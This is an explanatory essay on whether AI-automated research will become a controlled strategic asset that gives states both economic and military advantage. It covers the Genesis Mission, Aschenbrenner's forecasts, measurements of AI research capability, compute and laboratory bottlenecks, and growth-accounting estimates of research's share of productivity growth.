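# AI-automated research as a source of both economic and military power

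## The argument and the terms it uses

AI-automated research is research in which AI systems do tasks that human researchers used to do, from single steps such as writing simulation code to whole projects. Some AI developers and security analysts expect it to become the main way advanced AI makes a country richer and better armed. They reason that new industries and new weapons both come from science and engineering, so a country that speeds up both fields gets more of each from the same machines and people. If they are right, military and economic advantage become hard to tell apart, and governments may start to guard the means of doing research with AI as they guard uranium.

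The Genesis Mission, a programme of the US Department of Energy, is an early attempt to build such a system. The department funds civilian energy science and, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, looks after the country's nuclear warheads. The programme is based on an executive order of 24 November 2025 and coordinates the department's science, applied-energy and nuclear-weapons arms across all 17 national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reported that the department published 26 research goals for the programme in February 2026.

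Two of those goals, both in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, look very similar. One is to design materials with chosen properties. AI models would propose a material, laboratories would make and measure it, and the models would use the measurements to improve the next proposal. The department thinks this could cut the time to market from years or decades to between months and a few years, and batteries are first on its list of products. The other goal is to develop materials for the nuclear deterrent faster, using nearly the same loop. Simulations would screen the candidates, robotic laboratories would test them, and the results would refine the simulations. AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) would also take days, instead of the current months, to invent and test ways of purifying plutonium. The department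 offers this weapons workflow as a model for civilian factories in energy, chemicals and aerospace.

These are aims, and the secret part of the work will have to be kept separate from the rest. For another of the nuclear goals, the department says it must still develop rules for data that cross classification levels. But the method, much of the equipment and some of the people could serve either economic or military purposes. It is an open question whether a state that leads in this research can hold an economic lead without a military one, and what it will do to keep others from catching up.

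### Terms

Research and development (R&D) is the search for new knowledge and the work of turning it into something people can make and rely on. Development is often the slower part. The Department of Energy, in its goals, calls the gap between a discovery and a product that sells the "valley of death". Much research is also manual. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reproduces a US occupational survey in which the most important task of a medical scientist is handling toxic materials safely. American companies spend about $1 trillion a year on R&D, according to Epoch AI. The US Department of Defense planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025, according to the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026).

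A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Developers train it on very large amounts of data, using many thousands of specialised chips. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can run as many copies of the model as their chips allow. Pruet and colleagues write about systems that plan, reason and coordinate across many kinds of work, unlike narrow programs that recognise images or steer a missile in its last seconds of flight. Two other terms describe stronger systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and superintelligence means AI far better at that work than any person.

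Research capacity is everything a country needs to produce new science and technology with AI: models, chips, methods, data, laboratories and people. The Genesis Mission, for example, can draw on two resources that no rival can download. The first is a group of supercomputers that together perform more than 4 zettaflops (4 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second), according to *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026). The second is eighty years of nuclear records, including those of classified weapon tests. Many of these records exist only on paper or as photographs.

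Economic advantage means a lead over rivals in output, productivity or control of key industries. Military advantage means a lead in the ability to win, deter or coerce by force, including cyber operations. Both are relative, so a country whose income doubles gains no advantage if its rivals' incomes double too.

### The five premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. *AI can do much of the work of research.* It need not do all of it. The doubt concerns bottlenecks, steps that limit the whole process however fast the rest becomes. If AI designs a thousand battery materials in a week and the laboratory can test ten, the laboratory sets the pace.
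2. *Research is the main route by which AI yields advantage, in the economy and in war.* AI also does ordinary office work, and armies use it directly, to sort intelligence or fly drones. If most of the gain comes that way, the winners will be the countries that put AI to use most widely, whoever leads in research.
3. *The same research capacity serves both ends, so a state cannot separate them.* Fusion, here a political term and nothing to do with reactors, is the condition in which this premise holds. It asks for more than dual use, which only means that a thing has civilian and military applications. Steel is dual-use, yet an inspector can tell a tank from a tractor. With fusion the trouble starts earlier, before there is a product to inspect.
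4. *A lead in research capacity lasts long enough to matter.* Diffusion, the spread of a technology to rivals, works against it. How long is long enough depends on how quickly the leader can turn a discovery into a factory or a fielded weapon.
5. *A state can control the capacity.* Chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop. A method may be a page of notes, or something that a researcher remembers after changing jobs.

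The conclusion is that states will treat research capacity as a controlled strategic asset, meaning one that matters to rivalry between states and that they will not leave to firms or armed forces alone. Control can range from export licences and restricted access to government ownership.

The argument relies on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 33 per cent. But the conclusion could also come true for reasons outside the argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, had upset the balance of cybersecurity worldwide. A government could restrict such a model because it helps people break into computers, even if the government had no view on whether AI speeds up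 chemistry.

### Who has made the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He pictures superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human one. They would make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade, and he cites the Gulf War to show the advantage that a lead of even a few decades gives. They would also solve robotics. He thinks automating physical labour could plausibly raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year, with robot factories producing interceptors by the million and drones by the billion, so the economic lead would also provide a military one. In his view, a country that falls behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, can make up for it elsewhere,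 but it could not make up for a rival's superintelligence. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he argues that the leader would not need godlike inventions to win.

This version is demanding because Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so fast that progress keeps accelerating. His view belongs to a family that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, AI takes over AI research, and the leader's advantage then grows by itself until nobody can catch up. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons and becomes able to disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. They note that this also assumes the leader keeps its own AI under control, which people who hold what they call the "extinction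 doctrine" deny. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any state a weapon that overturns the balance of power. The five premises are weaker than the dominance doctrine. For example, a lead of several years in materials science could satisfy them without an intelligence explosion.

The heads of the large AI companies have focused on the benefits. Amodei predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). According to Epoch AI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that faster scientific progress "may surpass everything else" among the effects of AGI. A few months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*,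 he suggested that perhaps nothing about advanced AI matters as much as its use to speed up AI research, and imagined a decade's research done in a year, or in a month. None of these statements is about rivalry between states, so they support at most the economic half of premise 2, and they come from people who sell AI. Epoch AI's analysts object that nobody has backed the view with rigorous economics.

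Amodei has since made the link to national power himself, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that if AI becomes anything close to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", it will probably be the most important factor in a country's military and economic strength. He imagines 100 million of these virtual geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to weapons R&D, general science, military strategy, drone manufacture and intelligence work. The example illustrates premise 3, since the state can move its researchers from medicine to missiles by giving them a new task. It supports premise 2 less well, because 30 million of the geniuses work on strategy, manufacture and intelligence, which are not research, and only 20 million work on science and weapons R&D.

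Pruet and colleagues are more careful, and put most of their argument as questions. They see a growing case that AI will speed up science, but few measurements of how much, and "no sound ability to project into the future". They ask readers to suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Ten years later, the field would have made a century's progress, and the last of the twelve *Columbia*-class missile submarines that the United States plans would not yet have made its first deployment. Those submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them. The paper also treats the same acceleration as a source of national wealth and resources. Its list of scientific advances that could unsettle deterrence includes better batteries, which would keep unmanned craft going for longer, so the battery in the Genesis Mission's plans has a military use as well as a civilian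 one.

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with long ties to the armed forces, distinguish two ways in which AI could shift the balance of power. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", for example a way to find and exploit flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that is so effective that the first strike decides the conflict. It might also cause a slower, systemic shift as armed forces adopt it at scale, for instance by changing whether it is easier to hide or to find. The two routes depend on premise 4 to different degrees. A lead of months might be enough for a wonder weapon, if the side that holds it is willing to strike. A systemic shift takes as long as armed forces take to reorganise, and a rival can use that time to copy.

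### Forecast and recommendation

Writers on the subject often slide between forecasting that states will control research capacity and recommending that they do so. Events can refute the forecast, but refuting the recommendation requires showing that state control would do more harm than good or that something else would work better.

Aschenbrenner is the clearest case of a writer combining prediction with advocacy. In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in his series, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of AGI project, with the leading companies merged into it more or less voluntarily and the core researchers moved to a secure site. He says this might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing more than nationalisation. He writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but the same essay has a section on why the project is "the only way"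 and says that if it is coming anyway, "earlier seems better". *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in the American magazine *The New Atlantis*, fairly says that he "both calls for and expects" a Manhattan Project for AGI.

The forecast gives dates, so its predictions can be checked. Dubach did this in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. Most of the political predictions had not come true. The companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in spending, and export controls had become looser. These findings are provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later, but they suggest that the technology can arrive roughly on schedule even if the state does not act as predicted.

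*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024), a reply to Aschenbrenner, grants that AGI is coming and will be essential to military competition, but points out that electricity, steel and computing were essential too, and governments took over none of them. They bought what they needed on the open market and kept secret only the last few steps that turn an ordinary input into a bomber. On this view, the premises leave out whether controlling the whole industry is worthwhile when controlling the final steps would do. The crux is whether a frontier model is more like electricity, which is useless to an army until engineers have built much else around it, or more like a finished weapon. A commenter on the post answered that AI, unlike electricity, has a single hard step that a government could block, in its chips and giant training clusters. Stolen weights would give a rival the result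 of that step, the commenter argued, so the model is worth guarding even if it is only an input.

The forecast may also help bring about what it predicts. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls Aschenbrenner's narrative "performative" and argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes a dangerous race more likely. A government that believes the five premises may restrict access to its research, and its rivals may then do the same whether or not the premises are true.

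People who accept similar premises also disagree about what to do. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. He also wants mandatory outside testing of the strongest models, including their ability to automate R&D. He does not want the state to own the technology, because he doubts that either governments or companies can safely hold it alone. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, instead proposes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. It starts from the premise that a state close to building superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so the rivals would probably threaten to sabotage the project, for instance by cyberattack, before it could succeed.

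## How much research AI can do, and what holds it back

The claim that AI can do research may mean that AI helps researchers as a tool, completes whole projects, or improves AI itself. Evidence for one of these may not support the others, though writers often cite it as if it did. If AI lets a programmer work twice as fast, that is poor evidence that a model could run a battery project alone, and a model that finds cheaper ways to train models may be no better at chemistry. Premise 1 has to hold in the fields that produce industries and weapons.

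### AI as a tool

Even the simplest kind of help is hard to measure. In early 2025, an experiment by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. METR (2026) concluded that its second study probably understated the benefit, because it missed many of the keenest users of AI and the tasks on which they expected the most help. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May 2026, the median technical worker reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Respondents also estimated that the tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about when METR's first experiment measured a slowdown. Self-reports therefore probably overstate the benefit, though the two groups of workers differed.

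Companies have better data on activity than on results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at list prices. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but the company also had many more chips than in 2025. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these figures imply.

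### The steps of a project

A research project runs from a question to a hypothesis, an experiment, an analysis and a decision about what to do next. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research more finely, into over sixty tasks in six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human help. At 3, AI does large chunks and a person puts them together. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so researchers know more about how well AI handles the middle of a project than about how well it chooses what to study.

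People still choose most of the questions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch's groups and found that high-level planning was a minimal share, although every group had grown since January. Models are also mediocre judges of other people's plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal experienced researchers had preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for a human colleague and 50 per cent by chance. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven frontier models barely beat chance at grading research pitches in management. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both the frontier models and human experts, so missing training data may explain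 part of the weakness.

Both tests score models on agreement with human judges, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark.

AI contributes most to building and running experiments. Agents write and debug the code, prepare data and increasingly watch training runs for faults. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents still need steering, though. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

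### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models propose experiments and interpret the results, the steps before and after coding. The same coding agent did the programming for every model and every human expert. The eight tasks came from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single specialised chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each task and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

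They measured efficiency by compute, meaning processing power. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

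The quality of the final result doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Recent models get to a good result much sooner, but the best result they can reach within the budget is improving at the same pace as before.

None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts did not invent anything either, and most of their submissions combined published methods. The result may reflect what anyone can do in 40 chip-hours as much as a weakness of the models.

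People were better at interpreting results. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, and seldom stopped an experiment early unless the code had a bug. The tasks also suit machines because a program usually gives a clear score in under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance with so few tasks, and the experts in the baseline had been able to see their scores. Still, few engineers in a factory or weapons laboratory get a reliable score in ten minutes.

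### Whole projects

Mathematics has the clearest cases of AI completing a project. On 5 October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two assumptions that theorists had used for years to argue that other problems are hard. The first concerns finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The obvious method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and theorists assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. They assumed the same about the n³ steps for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. A research breakthrough need not give anyone an economic or military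 advantage, and the practical gain here is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent by itself saves about 1 per cent of the steps.

A day later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. A drug company could not survive that success rate, but in mathematics a failed attempt uses only computing time, and a computer can often check a success. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code for such checks, according to the Xena Project. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Other people had posed the problems, but once a problem was chosen, the model did nearly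 all the work.

In biology it is harder to say when a project is complete. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. In early October nobody knew what the system did. Credit for the finding is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. If Mestre is right about the guidance,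 this is a case of people using AI as a tool. Either way, the agents completed a search, but working out what the enzymes do will take laboratory experiments.

### Bottlenecks

A drug can still need years of work after AI has done its part. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is the last large test before approval, which the lead investigator expected to take three to four years if things went well, according to the company's announcement. Even if AI could design a drug in an afternoon, patients would still have to take it for long enough to show whether it worked.

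Economists describe such limits with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent cheaper relative to experiments, a cost-minimising laboratory will raise its ratio of researchers to experiments by about σ per cent. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely replace experiments. When it is below 1, a shortage of either limits what the other can add, and at 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

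Take a battery laboratory whose output Y depends on researcher effort L and experiments E, with equal weights:

Y = (½Lʳ + ½Eʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

If Y, L and E all equal 1 today and σ is 0.7, r is about −0.43. If AI then multiplies researcher effort by ten while the number of experiments stays the same, output rises to 2.4. A hundred times the effort gives 3.7, and a thousand times gives 4.5. Because r is negative, Lʳ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so even unlimited researcher effort would raise the laboratory's output only to (½)^(−2.33), or about five times today's level.

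The ceiling depends on the elasticity and on the weight of experiments, w. For any σ below 1, it is w^(−σ/(1−σ)) times today's output.

| Elasticity (σ) | Experiments weigh 25% | Experiments weigh 50% | Experiments weigh 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 262,000 | 512 | 13 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The weights roughly correspond to how the laboratory divides its budget at the start. With equal weights, raising the elasticity σ from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the ceiling a hundredfold, so a modest error in σ can change the prediction from a useful boost to a revolutionary one. Doubling the number of experiments doubles the ceiling, which is a reason to build robotic laboratories. The example also assumes that AI adds more researchers of the same quality. Better researchers learn more from each experiment, and TasteVal's multiplier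 measures how much more. If the battery laboratory could learn 2.3 times as much from each test, the ceiling would rise from about 5 to about 12.

The 0.7 figure comes from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI used it to illustrate how bottlenecks could stop AI research from accelerating, and said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the one serious attempt since then to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for compute. It uses 27 annual records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to measure how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The resulting elasticity was 2.58, which means that substitution is easy and limited compute would not cap what extra researchers could achieve. Whitfill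 and Wu then allowed for the possibility that ideas for large models need large experiments, so that each useful experiment takes more compute as models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory does not permit a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that no substitution is possible and extra researchers are almost useless without more compute.

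Poor data are part of the problem. Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. Their staff counts include people who do no research. The data end in 2024, and they assumed that AI had contributed no research labour by then. Even a perfect estimate from those years would show only how companies traded off people against chips in ordinary proportions, and it may be a poor guide to a company with a thousand AI researchers for every human one.

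Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, though less so if the company varied AI labour instead of human staff. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

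### Whether software alone could feed an intelligence explosion

AI is already speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The central estimate is 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts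 for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The speed-up comes mainly from AI helping human researchers, according to Globaia's account of the assessment. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise states that the company has not built a model that designs and develops its successor without people.

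Software alone could feed an intelligence explosion only if the feedback loop sustained itself with a fixed number of people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop would have to be, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. A 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of training methods adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on this index. The loop sustains itself if those 0.065 points add more than 1 per cent to the research effort behind the next gain, or about 15 per cent per point. This threshold assumes that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, as it roughly has in the past, when both tripled each year.

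The observed figure is lower, at 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold boost from AI after the company's models had gained about 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the boost. But they also think the gain from each point has been increasing, so the loop could be stronger today than its average over the past two years.

Jaffe and Sherburn add an effect missing from this estimate, which is that a more capable model also chooses better experiments. This is like having more compute. On the trend since December 2025, it would add about 15 per cent to effective experimental compute per point. The loop could then sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself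 only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also uses the word "naive" for a projection from METR's findings, in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds.

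The main disagreement is about whether limited compute would prevent an explosion driven by software alone. In Whitfill and Wu's model, such an explosion is plausible if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is above 1. Below 1, each discovery would have to make the next so much easier that even a fixed human staff could have set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. Epoch AI considers a software-only explosion unlikely by default. It notes that, among the software fields it compared, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in experimental compute, which suggests that the experiments mattered.

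*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways around the shortage. Researchers could learn more from small experiments, make large ones more efficient, or find improvements that need no experiment. But the paper warns that past estimates of what research yields come from years when compute was growing fast, so some gains attributed to software may have come from chips. Some problems also have to be solved in order, however many researchers are available. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a different obstacle, the tasks that only people can do. More efficient AI supplies more labour for the other tasks, but the human ones still delay the project until AI becomes capable enough to do them.

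An explosion could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at work that needs other skills or data. Premise 1 would then hold for AI research but remain doubtful for much of engineering.

### Where thought sets the pace, and where testing does

AI can already do much of the research in mathematics, theoretical computer science and parts of software, where a model can make thousands of attempts and a proof checker or test program can reject most of the bad ones. These fields include the cryptography behind the AI-assisted records for factoring RSA numbers set in September 2026.

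AI research experiments run on computers and need no cell cultures or furnaces, but the largest ones need computers that are scarce. Computational chemistry and the search for new enzymes go quickly until somebody has to make the material or test what the enzyme does.

In medicine, batteries, metals and most machinery, physical testing limits how fast research can go. Epoch AI judged that, of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, but for only one of the five most important. AI can still help a great deal by choosing better candidates to test, so that fewer fail. Robots can run more tests at once, but they cannot make a battery age faster under normal use. A country with excellent models and few laboratories would therefore gain most in mathematics and software, and much less in drugs, batteries or missiles.

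## Whether AI's economic value comes mainly from research

An AI agent that can plan experiments can probably also process insurance claims, a job that employs many more people. The economic half of premise 2 holds only if a country would gain more from using AI to speed up science than from using it to automate ordinary work. The record of past growth suggests that it would not, but economists disagree about how to interpret that record and how far it applies to AI.

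### Growth accounting

Growth accounting is the standard way to divide an economy's growth among its causes. It starts from labour productivity, the output of an average hour of work. Output per hour can rise because workers have more capital to work with (machines, buildings, software) or because they are better educated or more experienced. It can also rise when neither of these changes, and economists call that part total factor productivity, or TFP:

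growth in output per hour = α × growth in capital per hour + (1 − α) × growth in skills + TFP growth

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third. Statisticians measure the other terms and find TFP by subtraction. It therefore includes new technology, but also better management, economies of scale, the movement of workers into jobs that suit them better, and any errors in the other figures.

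Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.0 per cent a year from 1987 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). More capital per hour accounts for 0.9 percentage points of this, better skills for 0.3 and total factor productivity (TFP) for 0.9 (the parts exceed the total because of rounding). The Bureau attributes only 0.2 points of the TFP growth to research and development.

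### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used an earlier version of these figures in their 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Labour productivity had grown by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1988 and TFP by about 0.8 per cent, and research funded by private firms contributed 0.2 points of the TFP growth. For government research they relied on Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), who traced the effects of changes in US research budgets since the Second World War and attributed a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points, to public research. All research together then accounts for about 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labour productivity growth.

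Capital accounts for about half of growth, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing methods. American firms spend about five times as much on capital as on research. Erdil and Barnett take this as a sign that these estimates are roughly right, since the ratio of spending matches the ratio of contributions to growth.

They then compare the elasticities of output with respect to labour and research, meaning the percentage by which output rises when each input rises by 1 per cent. In the United States the labour elasticity is about 0.6, which they put at around five times the research elasticity, so the latter must be about 0.12. If AI added 10 per cent to the country's labour and nothing else changed, output would rise by 5.9 per cent (1.1^0.6 ≈ 1.059). Adding 10 per cent to its research instead would raise output by 1.2 per cent (1.1^0.12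 ≈ 1.012).

A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues treated research as the source of all TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett consider that assumption unsupported, but calculate that it would give research a higher elasticity, about 0.3. Ten per cent more research would then raise output by 2.9 per cent, only half as much as 10 per cent more labour would.

The 0.3 depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out the model. If A is the level of technology and R is research effort,

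growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how much harder each improvement becomes as technology advances. A permanent increase in research, R, therefore speeds up progress only until improvements become hard enough to offset the extra effort. In the long run, technology is proportional to R^(λ/β). American data fit a β of about 3 if λ is 1, so the long-run elasticity of technology with respect to research is about a third.

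β varies widely around this average from industry to industry. It is only about 0.2 for the density of transistors on a chip, but about 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. By the same formula, 10 per cent more chip research would eventually raise density by about 60 per cent, while 10 per cent more soybean research would raise yields by about 1.5 per cent. These gains may take a long time to arrive. In Jones's illustrations, an economy with a β of 3 takes about a decade to get halfway back to its normal growth rate after a boost, but one with a β of 0.2 takes one or two centuries. Even so, a state that wants to lead in chips has a better reason to invest in research than it would if β for chips were close to the national average.

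### How many AI workers there are

Comparing equal percentage increases in research labour and all labour makes research look worse than it is, because the increase in all labour needs far more AI. Erdil and Barnett themselves estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so adding 10 per cent to all labour would take roughly 20 times as many AI workers as adding 10 per cent to research labour.

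The table applies their elasticities to compare the two uses of the same AI workforce, in multiples of today's output. The comparison assumes that an AI worker is as good as a person at either job, that laboratories expand along with the number of researchers, and that the elasticities do not change as the workforce grows.

| Number of AI workers | All in ordinary jobs | All in research, elasticity 0.12 | All in research, elasticity 0.3 |
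|---|---|---|---|
| As many as today's researchers | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| 20 times as many | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times as many | 11 | 2.3 | 8 |

When AI workers are scarce, a country gains about three times as much from using them as researchers as from giving them ordinary work, even at the lower elasticity. With 20 times as many, the better use depends on which elasticity is right. With a thousand times as many, the country gains more from ordinary work at both elasticities. A country with that many would do both kinds of work, but most of the gains from research would take years to arrive, while ordinary work such as claims processing is useful from the first day.

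A firm that uses AI to process claims keeps most of the savings, but much of the benefit of a discovery goes to other firms. Erdil and Barnett conclude that companies will mostly use AI for ordinary jobs. They are probably right, but this means private firms may do too little research with AI, even when research would be the better use of it for the country.

### What the accounts leave out

The Bureau's 0.2 points cover only the spillovers from private research, which are the benefits to firms other than the one that paid for it. The Bureau counts the direct return to the investor as part of capital, where it adds another 0.1 points. The total effect includes both, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D)*. But in the December 2025 version of their paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered their estimate of government research's share of TFP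 growth from a quarter to a fifth. With the direct return added and the lower government share, research accounts for about a quarter of the growth in labour productivity instead of a fifth.

The treatment of capital makes a bigger difference. Firms buy more machines partly because somebody has invented better ones, so part of capital's contribution to growth is due to research. Jones avoids this problem by measuring capital relative to output. That ratio has hardly changed since the 1950s, so in his accounts capital contributes nothing to growth. American income per person grew by about 2 per cent a year. Jones credits 0.5 percentage points of this to education, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work and 0.3 to better use of talent as discrimination declined. He credits the remaining 1.0 point, half of the total, to ideas.

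He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. His last figure is again a remainder, and it includes ideas from foreign researchers and from people who aren't counted as researchers, such as the founders of new firms. Research in the ordinary sense therefore probably accounts for between a quarter and a half of growth, which is more than a fifth but not enough to make it the main source.

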